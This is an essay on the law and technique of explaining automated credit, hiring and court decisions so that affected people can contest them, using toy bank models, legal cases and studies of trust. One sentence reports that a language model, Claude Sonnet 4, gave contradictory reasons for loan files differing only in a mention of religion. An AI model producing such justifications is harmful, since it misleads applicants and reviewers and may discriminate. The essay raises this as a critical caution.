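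A large attribution could also have drawn attention to the test, but a small one does not show that a factor had no effect. When a program compares a rejected woman with a successful woman, her sex gets an attribution of zero, whatever the model would have decided had she been a man. A factor can also be too small to appear among the main reasons and still change a close decision. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* argues that an applicant should be able to contest a rejection if the employer would have accepted her had her race been different, even if race was not the primary reason.

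The features that matter for detecting discrimination are mostly ones a person can't change, and a search for recourse leaves those out. The paper therefore concludes that one counterfactual cannot be expected to serve both purposes. A thorough check for discrimination also takes many counterfactuals, because three yes-or-no traits can be changed alone or together in seven ways, and ten traits in 1,023. A computer can run these quickly, but the employer has little reason to publish the unfavorable ones. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh call the selective use of convenient explanations "explanation hacking".

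### A model that is wrong about people like her

A model can misjudge someone even when it uses only lawful factors and they are recorded correctly. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* describes a hypothetical patient, Yaojun, a vegan whom a hospital's model puts at high risk of chronic fatigue. He learns that the model would not have rated him high-risk if he ate meat. For most people the pattern makes sense, because vegan diets tend to contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. He can tell from the counterfactual that the prediction rests on a pattern that does not fit him, but only if he knows enough about iron and anaemia, and only if the hospital happens to send him this counterfactual rather than another true one.

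Freiesleben and colleagues are more sceptical about how much such a conflict with background knowledge can prove. They call a decision epistemically correct if it applies the bank's threshold to the true probability of repayment for people with the applicant's features. The bank has only an estimate of that probability, and an explanation that conflicts with common sense may not show that the estimate is bad.

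Suppose a network refuses the applicant at an income of 30,000 euros but would approve her at 30,010. If two people that similar ought to get the same decision, one of the two decisions must be wrong, but it may be the approval. Or suppose LIME indicates that asking for a bigger loan would improve her chances. If a bigger loan should not improve them, as common sense suggests, and LIME's formula fits the model well enough, some of the model's estimates for cases close to hers must be off. Those estimates could still all fall on the correct side of the threshold, in which case no decision is wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that such conflicts establish only that the model has an error somewhere among cases close to hers, and most models have errors somewhere.

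Common sense can also be mistaken. A bank has good reason to treat otherwise similar applicants aged 17 and 18 differently, and a very high income can go with irregular self-employment and a lower chance of repayment.

The two papers disagree less than this suggests, because they set different standards. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* is about when information shows a serious enough possibility of error to require a review. Freiesleben and colleagues ask what should make the institution reverse its decision. Yaojun's counterfactual is enough to require a review, and his diagnosis may be enough to reverse the decision.

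Freiesleben and colleagues call a fact like the diagnosis overruling evidence, meaning something the model did not consider that would change the result. Other examples are the earlier drafts, handwritten notes and version history that a student accused of cheating might produce. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that an ideal model with more information makes, on average, no more wrong decisions than an ideal model with less. But the proof assumes that the extra information is available about everyone, and people contesting a decision will submit whatever helps them. The bank also has no formula for how a new document changes the odds, so the applicant has to argue the point with a person. An explanation can help her by showing which fact to look for, even if the explanation is not itself a ground for reversal.

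They also count disagreement between equally good models as grounds for contesting a decision. Models A and B refuse the toy applicant and model C approves her. Whichever answer is right, at least one model is wrong about her, so one picked at random has at least a one-third chance of being wrong. In general, this chance is at least the share of models that approve or the share that refuse, whichever is smaller.

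The models' disagreement is a good reason to distrust the procedure in her case, but it does not mean the refusal has a one-third chance of being wrong. If she really is a bad risk, the model that is wrong is C, which the bank did not use. The disagreement therefore seems a better argument for a human review than for overturning the decision.

### A policy that is wrong for everyone

The fault may lie in what the institution is trying to do. For instance, the toy bank's threshold of 0.5 may be too strict. The applicant can learn from a counterfactual how to reach the threshold and from an attribution what kept her below it, but neither helps her judge whether the threshold is reasonable. To judge that, she would want to know how many refused applicants would have repaid, which the bank cannot observe directly because it did not lend to them.

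A developer can also train a model to predict the wrong thing. For example, a developer may use health costs in place of health needs because costs are easier to measure, but a patient who needs care may have cost little so far. An explanation of how the inputs affect the output would not reveal this substitution, because the prediction target is not an input. But an explanation can sometimes expose a bad policy. A student who learns that her predicted grade would have been higher if her school had done better in the past can object to that policy without using statistics.

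Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately set such disputes aside and hold the institution only to its own principles. This makes their argument easier to use in a negotiation, because the bank cannot reject its own aims, but it does not help an applicant who objects to those aims. Evidence about the whole population, collected by a regulator or a campaign group, may help her more than any explanation of her own score.

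### Letting people ask their own questions

Both papers propose that affected people should be able to choose an altered input and have the institution report what the model does with it. This takes the choice of counterfactual away from the institution and lets people use what only they know. Behm could have asked about the personality test, and an applicant who suspects discrimination could change the relevant trait, if the model receives it as an input.

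The best first question for the toy applicant is what score the model gives for her real figures. She enters an income of 30,000 euros and a debt of 4,000, and the model returns 0.52 instead of 0.40. This one query shows that something in the file is wrong, even if she has never seen the file and doesn't know which figure is wrong.

The papers propose limiting the number of queries. If the answers include scores, three well-chosen queries reveal the whole formula of model A. A network would take far more queries, but enough answers could still let someone copy it or infer sensitive information. People who understand the model can also adjust their applications to suit it, and those who are already well off are likely to be best at this. However, a limit might also stop an affected person from finding the evidence they need.

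People who can ask only a few questions need to know which ones to ask. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* compares them with a patient who has unexplained headaches. The patient knows everything about her own habits but needs a doctor to ask about the relevant one. The paper therefore takes up Vredenburgh's suggestion of case workers with legal and statistical knowledge, who would help people choose their questions and interpret the answers. It presents this as one possible arrangement and leaves open how much an institution should have to spend on it.

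Freiesleben and colleagues question whether an institution should automate its decisions at all if it cannot afford to support the people who contest them. They also argue that the GDPR may entitle people to submit test queries and to receive information about disagreement between models, although they rely partly on its non-binding preamble.

### What experiments with people have found

These proposals assume that people can understand the explanations they receive. State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) examined this assumption with legal experts in *The explanation dialogues*. They showed the experts explanations of a credit decision, using SHAP values and contrastive explanations, which describe similar cases with a different outcome. Nine experts completed a questionnaire and six gave interviews. The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information.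 Their views on whether an explanation complied with the GDPR depended closely on whether it would let the customer exercise her rights, and no method was clearly compliant.

Nine experts are too few to give meaningful percentages, and they were judging on behalf of customers rather than contesting refusals of their own. Still, a refused applicant is unlikely to find the same material easier than they did.

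Experiments with lay people often measure whether they trust a decision or think it fair, which is different from whether they can do anything with the explanation.

Trust was the main subject of research by University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin, announced in November 2026 in ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*. The researchers asked 859 adults in the UK to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group received an explanation of how the AI worked, another learned how it had reached its recommendation, and a third received no explanation. (Brian Barry, a law professor at Trinity, presented what appears to be the same research at a workshop in 2025. Trinity College Dublin's *Professor Brian Barry*, his staff page, lists the paper as *Explanation matters*.)

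On a scale from 1 to 7, participants' confidence that the process was reliable averaged 2.82 without an explanation and 4.22 with one. Their emotional trust rose from 2.72 to 3.60. Their intention to appeal averaged 5.26 without an explanation, 4.46 among those who learned how the AI worked, and 4.33 among those who learned how it had reached its recommendation. Even with an explanation, the average participant leaned towards appealing.

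### Are fewer appeals a good sign?

The researchers present the result as good news for courts, and it may be. Someone who understands why she lost can avoid the cost of a hopeless appeal. Feeling respected accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust, and respect matters for its own sake. Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, treat contesting a decision as a way to respect people's dignity as well as to correct errors.

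But the general description of the AI lowered participants' intention to appeal almost as much as the explanation of the outcome. A court could send the same description to everyone, including people whose rulings were wrong. Learning that a system is carefully built gives people some reason to expect a correct result, but it doesn't help them tell whether their own case is an exception. The participants also only imagined the ruling, so the explanations could raise their trust without being true of any real decision. An institution that wanted fewer appeals might conclude that reassuring people matters more than explaining their decisions accurately.

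The important question is who stops appealing after getting an explanation. Suppose a bank rightly refuses 80 people and wrongly refuses 20, and 60% of each group would appeal without an explanation. The figures in the table's other two rows are also hypothetical.

| Letter | Wrongly refused people who appeal (of 20) | Rightly refused people who appeal (of 80) | All appeals | Share of appeals that are justified |
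|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 12 | 48 | 60 | 20% |
| General reassurance | 8 | 32 | 40 | 20% |
| The data used, with a chance to test corrections | 18 | 22 | 40 | 45% |

Both letters cut the number of appeals by a third. Twelve wrongly refused people do not appeal after the reassuring letter, compared with two after the informative one. Neither a survey of trust nor a count of appeals would distinguish the two letters.

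An experiment could distinguish them by planting an error in half of the participants' files and comparing how many people in each half complain. Outside the laboratory, an institution could track the share of appeals that succeed, as long as its reviewers reliably recognise mistakes. According to the Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), no study specific to the UK justice system has measured how AI-assisted processes affect the people who go through them.

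## Whether a duty to explain can be met with deep networks

The sceptical argument assumes a duty to give *the* reason for a decision, but the law requires several more modest things. A lender that uses a deep network may be able to provide some of them and not others. The sceptical conclusion would follow only if at least one of these requirements were impossible to meet for every institution that uses a network.

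### The demands one by one

| What the applicant can demand | Can a lender with a deep network supply it? | Reservation |
|---|---|---|
| The data it used | Yes, by storing the inputs of each decision and sending them to her. | For a CV or a year of bank statements, the input is the whole document, so the list tells her little. |
| How it used them | Largely, by changing her inputs, rerunning the real network and reporting the results. | Each result covers only the combination the lender tested. |
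| How the criteria weighed against one another (§ 37a) | Partly, with attributions for groups of related criteria. | The numbers depend on the method and the reference, so she needs to know both. |
| Specific principal reasons (United States) | Mostly, by comparing her with people who only just passed and reporting the largest attributions. | A network assigns no points, so the lender cannot check its choice against the official methods. Near-ties can change the order. |
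| The role of the system | Yes, by describing the procedure and counting how often staff depart from the score. | Staff may follow the score more often than the written procedure suggests. |
| The main elements of the decision | Largely, with the score, the threshold, the inputs that made a difference and anything a loan officer added. | The officer may be wrong about what influenced him. |
| A way to challenge the decision | Yes, by correcting her data, rerunning the network and giving a reviewer the power to overrule it. | A reviewer who sees only the score has little basis for overruling it. |

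No single technique covers everything in the table. A counterfactual shows how the result depended on her debt but does not weigh debt against income, and an attribution does the reverse. Most techniques also provide neither a guarantee that their output is correct nor an estimate of confidence in it, so the lender has to supply both through its own tests.

The third row is the hardest, because a network may give the same criterion different weights for different people, as the neuron described earlier does with debt. A lender can report the average weight over all its customers, but that average may be wrong for the person who asked. Górski (2026) recounts in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* that the Amsterdam Court of Appeal and Austria's Federal Administrative Court considered disclosing general weights sufficient, while the Advocate General who advised the Court of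 Justice in the SCHUFA case also wanted the reasons for the particular result. Since the *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* ruling, general weights alone probably don't satisfy the GDPR, because the person must be able to understand how the company used her own data.

The first premise is therefore false as a description of current law, so the sweeping conclusion fails too. A narrower claim still holds, which is that lenders using deep networks will often do badly on the third and fourth rows.

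### Which techniques suit the AI Act

Sovrano and colleagues tried to work out which explanation techniques best fit the AI Act. They rated ten techniques relative to one another, from 1 to 5, on seven properties. They used ChatGPT to draft the ratings, then changed every one after reviewing the literature.

They read Article 86 as calling for an explanation that names only features that influenced the output, omits none that did, stays much the same for similar inputs and is short. Resistance to manipulation counts half. Their formula divides each rating by 5, averages the results within three groups and then averages the groups. SHAP has a 4 for stability and a 4 for resistance to manipulation, so its robustness is (0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8) / 1.5 = 0.80. Applied to the published ratings, the formula gives these results for four of the ten techniques (DiCE is a program that searches for several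 counterfactuals at once):

| | Faithfulness | Robustness | Brevity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| DiCE | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

SHAP's lead depends on generous ratings. Its 4 for stability seems too high given how often the top feature changed between runs in Hwang and colleagues' experiment. If that rating were 2, SHAP would still come first, at 0.71. But its two 5s for faithfulness apply only to exact calculations, and if one of them also dropped to 3, SHAP would fall to 0.64, behind anchors and DiCE. Sovrano and colleagues found that their ranking was not sensitive to the weight given to each legal requirement, but they did not test the effect of changing the ratings.

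DiCE loses most of its points because it can return different counterfactuals each time it is run. This fault is less serious than it seems, because all of the counterfactuals can be true and a person contesting a decision may find several useful. The researchers warn that the scores do not prove compliance, and a ranking of this kind could hardly do so. Article 86 also requires an explanation of the system's role in the decision-making procedure, which no technique for explaining a model can provide.

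### Who chooses the explanation

A lender that can meet a demand for an explanation in several ways will be tempted to choose the one that suits it. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues distinguish cooperative settings, such as engineers debugging their own model, from adversarial ones, such as a bank facing a customer who may sue. People who deal with each other repeatedly have a motive to explain themselves honestly, because they will be trusted less later if they don't. A bank has less of this motive with a refused applicant, who may get one letter and never deal with it again.

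The bank can shape the explanation in that letter without lying, because it chooses first the model and then the technique, the settings and the reference. On German credit data with twenty features, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person. When they tried a typical applicant's counterfactuals from one type of model on another type that had reached the same decision, fewer than half worked.

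Suppose the toy bank switches to model F, which also counts where the applicant lives:

score = 0.01 × income − 0.02 × debt − 0.12 × district + 0.42

District is 1 for one part of town and 0 elsewhere. The applicant lives in that part and scores 0.30 − 0.20 − 0.12 + 0.42 = 0.40. If the bank compares her with a neighbour who earns 40 and owes 5, her district gets an attribution of zero. If it compares her with someone who has the neighbour's income and debt but lives elsewhere, her district gets −0.12, a larger effect than that of income or debt. Both calculations are correct, but she would have scored 0.52 and got the loan if she had lived elsewhere, and the bank can leave this out by comparing her with the neighbour.

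Anyone allowed to run the model could discover it by changing one number. Bordt and colleagues therefore think that an examiner with such access should ignore the bank's explanations and test the model directly. Some laws already take this approach. New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of automated hiring tools and requires employers to give notice that they are using one, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

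But most refused applicants will never have an examiner, and an explanation may prompt them to ask for one. Lawmakers can also take some of the choices away from the bank, either by fixing the reference, as the American commentary nearly does by naming two averages, or by letting the applicant decide which change to test. If she asks what her score would be in another district, the bank can't pick a comparison that suits it. The conflict of interest is a strong reason not to let lenders design their own explanations, but a much weaker reason to give up on explanations.

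### Models that people can read

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin urged developers to stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. With a scorecard, the bank can read off the weights that § 37a requires and the points that the American commentary assumes.

Rudin disputes the usual objection that readable models are less accurate, arguing that the difference is often negligible for data in tables, where every column already means something. Bordt and colleagues also found small differences in experiments they ran for another purpose. On the German credit data, logistic regression, a simple method that gives each input one weight, was 74% accurate, and a large collection of decision trees was 76%. On records of diabetes patients, a linear model was 71% accurate and a collection of trees 74%. Both datasets are small, so the gaps could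 be partly chance, and neither comparison included a deep network.

If a gap of two points were real, a bank that decides 10,000 applications a year would make about 200 more mistakes with the readable model, including refusals of some people who would have repaid. But every refused applicant could get an exact account of the calculation. Many lenders may not face this choice. Górski cites research in which banks tended to prefer simpler models that were accurate enough.

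Rudin's case is harder to make for photos and text. People could not make sense of a formula with a separate weight for each pixel. An institution can sometimes split the task instead. A network might extract the monthly income and the number of missed payments from a year of bank statements, and a scorecard would then turn these figures into a decision. The applicant could check the figures against her own statements. The scorecard would miss any information that nobody had thought to extract, and the network's advantage may have come from that information.

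Even a readable model does not explain everything an applicant might ask about, such as why debt should count double. Bordt and colleagues expect such models to be harder to manipulate, but they knew of no research on what happens when the person building one has a reason to hide something.

### Justification instead of explanation

Górski's objection would stand even if every technique worked perfectly, because it rests on the difference between explaining a decision and justifying it. A judgment has to contain the facts, the rules and an argument that connects them, but not an account of what happened in the judge's brain or mind during the hearing. Polish courts rarely depart from the opinions of expert witnesses, but they cannot justify a ruling just by stating that an expert has decided the matter. Górski thinks that a bank using a credit score should likewise owe a refused borrower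 the facts of her case, the relevant law and contract terms, and an argument that she can challenge. Górski wants this in addition to a technical explanation, which on its own amounts to a "regulatory fiction".

This is attractive for people who want to contest a decision. An applicant who is told "Your debt lowered your score by 0.10" has little to dispute. If she is told "We refuse people whose debts exceed a quarter of their income, because too many of them default", she can challenge either the rule or the claim about defaults.

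But a bank could write the second sentence even if its network followed no such rule. Górski mentions the American case of *Loomis*, in which courts accepted a secret risk score from a program called COMPAS because the decision had a separate rationale. A defendant in that position can answer the stated reasons but cannot examine the score that may have influenced them. Górski also suggests that language models could write the justifications, with a layer of fixed rules to support them. That suggestion calls for caution, because Claude Sonnet 4 gave contradictory reasons for two loan files that differed only in a sentence about religion.

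A bank can guard against invented justifications by testing them on the network. If the network approves many people whose debts exceed a quarter of their income, the bank is not applying the rule stated in its letter. After *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, that would be a serious fault. So even when the bank gives a justification, it still needs the causal account to show that the justification is sincere.

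*The Case Against Explainability* (2023) raises a different problem. In law, having to give reasons is meant to affect the person who gives them. An official who has to write down why she is refusing a benefit may notice that she has no good reason and change her mind. A program that explains a network's output afterwards has no such effect on the network, and the paper warns that it can be good at making the decision look authoritative.

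This is right about the network, but the duty falls on the bank. If the bank's staff had to sign a thousand letters that gave "district" as the reason, somebody might well ask whether the model should use it. Congress expected that having to give reasons would affect American lenders in much the same way. The effect depends on someone at the bank reading the letters, so it is lost if the bank generates and sends them automatically.

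### The comparison with human officials

People who defend explanations of networks often point out that human decision-makers are no better at explaining their decisions. A loan officer who cites an applicant's debt may have reacted to her accent without knowing it, but the law still accepts his reasons. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017), by lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists, recommended holding AI systems to a similar standard to humans for the time being, and described this as generally feasible, if sometimes onerous.

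A network's decisions are in one respect much easier to test than a person's. A bank can rerun its network as often as it likes with any change to the application, but nobody can rerun a loan officer's decision with a different name on the file. If a duty to explain required the true causes of a decision, human officials would fall further short of it than networks do.

Unlike the network, the officer can also answer a follow-up question, see that a fact missing from the form matters, and be held to what he said when the next applicant has the same debt. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, nobody did these things. According to Górski, opaque risk-assessment tools contributed to discrimination against families, and the authorities relied on the results because the "computer said so". It seems fairer to compare whole procedures than to compare a network with a person. A network may be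 easier to hold to account than an unsupervised loan officer, but probably only if an informed reviewer can overturn its decisions.

Defenders also argue that an approximate explanation with stated limits is better than none. Wachter and colleagues go further and argue that counterfactuals meet and even exceed what the GDPR requires. Whether an approximate explanation helps depends on whether the reader understands its limits. The applicant with the wrong debt in her file would have been better off with no letter than with one telling her to earn more. Douglas asks whether there is reliable evidence that explanations of AI outputs suit the law's purposes. There is little such evidence so far, and the legal experts whom State and colleagues consulted were unconvinced.

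### Nobody can owe the impossible

Suppose a court did insist on something a network cannot provide, such as one fixed weight for each criterion that holds for every applicant. Under an old legal maxim, nobody can be obliged to do the impossible. But the maxim doesn't determine whether lawmakers have to relax the demand or lenders have to stop using such networks where it applies. Meeting the demand is impossible only while using such a network, so either change would solve the problem.

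The CFPB, in its withdrawn circular, and the Court of Justice both took the view that a company cannot escape a duty to explain its decisions by using a model too complex to explain. We rarely excuse people from an impossibility of their own making. A company that has to keep its accounts for ten years, and prints them in ink that fades within one, cannot plead that it is unable to produce them. Bordt and colleagues reach the same result by a different argument. They write that if legislators want explainability in a strong sense, "black-boxes simply cannot be used", although this may impede innovation.

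Anyone who wants to relax the duty therefore has to show that no permitted method could both meet it and do the task adequately, not merely that the alternatives cost more. This claim is somewhat plausible for medical scans, since a scorecard cannot process an image, though a doctor can read the scan and give reasons. It is weak for ordinary loans, because lenders used scorecards for decades and the loss of accuracy seems small. Relaxing the duty is also harder to justify if the network's extra accuracy mostly raises the bank's profits, because the applicant would lose her explanation mainly for the bank's benefit.

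Those who want to exclude deep networks from these decisions have to identify a legal requirement that a network cannot meet. Giving "the reason" for a decision does not qualify, because no legal text requires it. They also have to show that the replacement would give better explanations, which is doubtful if the replacement is a loan officer working from experience. Finally, they have to justify the exclusion to the people whom a less accurate model would wrongly refuse.

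Another option is to keep both the duty and the network, and to decide case by case whether to rely on the network. Its decisions may be easy to explain for most applicants even if they are impossible to explain for some. Where retrained models give different results for an applicant, or a counterfactual holds only in a tiny region around one set of figures, the bank could have a loan officer decide the case afresh and give their own reasons. These reviews would take staff time, which would give the bank a motive to choose a model that is easier to explain.

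### What a deployer could supply now

A bank could begin by telling the person affected what data it used, where each figure came from and how to correct it. This takes little work and is more useful than any attribution for dealing with mistakes in the file. The bank also has to keep a copy of the exact model behind each decision. If it overwrites the old model whenever it retrains, nobody can rerun the decision later.

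The bank could then test its counterfactuals on retrained models before sending them. For the toy applicant, only the higher income leads to approval under all three models (A, B and C), so a letter that mentions just one change should mention that one. Model C would have approved her without any change, which is a good reason to offer her a review without waiting for a complaint. If the bank also reports attributions and the order of two reasons keeps changing between runs, as it would for her, the bank should call them equally important.

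Error rates for similar people are harder to supply. Suppose the bank once had a lower threshold and lent to 200 people with scores between 0.35 and 0.45, of whom 88 (44%) repaid. With so few people, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 51%. These figures would show the applicant roughly how well a score of 0.40 predicts whether she would repay, which is close to the meaning of *Aussagekraft* in § 37a. A bank that has never lent to anyone scoring below 0.5 could get such figures only by approving some people it would normally refuse.

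None of this helps her much unless a person with the power to change the result reviews her case. The reviewer needs the file, the test results, any new evidence she sends, and enough time to read them. The bank should also count how often its reviewers change a decision. If they have handled 5,000 cases and never changed one, the review is most likely a formality.

A court or regulator needs more than the applicant does. *Dun & Bradstreet*, a commentary on the 2025 ruling, calls it a "pyrrhic victory" for people who want to contest AI decisions, because the limits on technical disclosure and the burdensome procedure for weighing trade secrets make it harder for them to assess a system independently. Giving public authorities access could partly make up for this. Górski notes that Article 74(13) of the AI Act already allows market surveillance authorities to see source code.

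An examiner would learn little from source code alone, because a neural network's behaviour depends mostly on its weights. They would also need the stored model, the training data and permission to run the model on files they choose. Bordt and colleagues caution that such an examination takes a great deal of skilled work, and that even with full access an examiner would struggle to show that a developer had chosen one reasonable setting over another for a bad reason. Some questions are much easier to answer, such as how addresses affect model F's decisions. A regulator can change the district in every refused applicant's file, run the model again and count how many of them would have got the loan.
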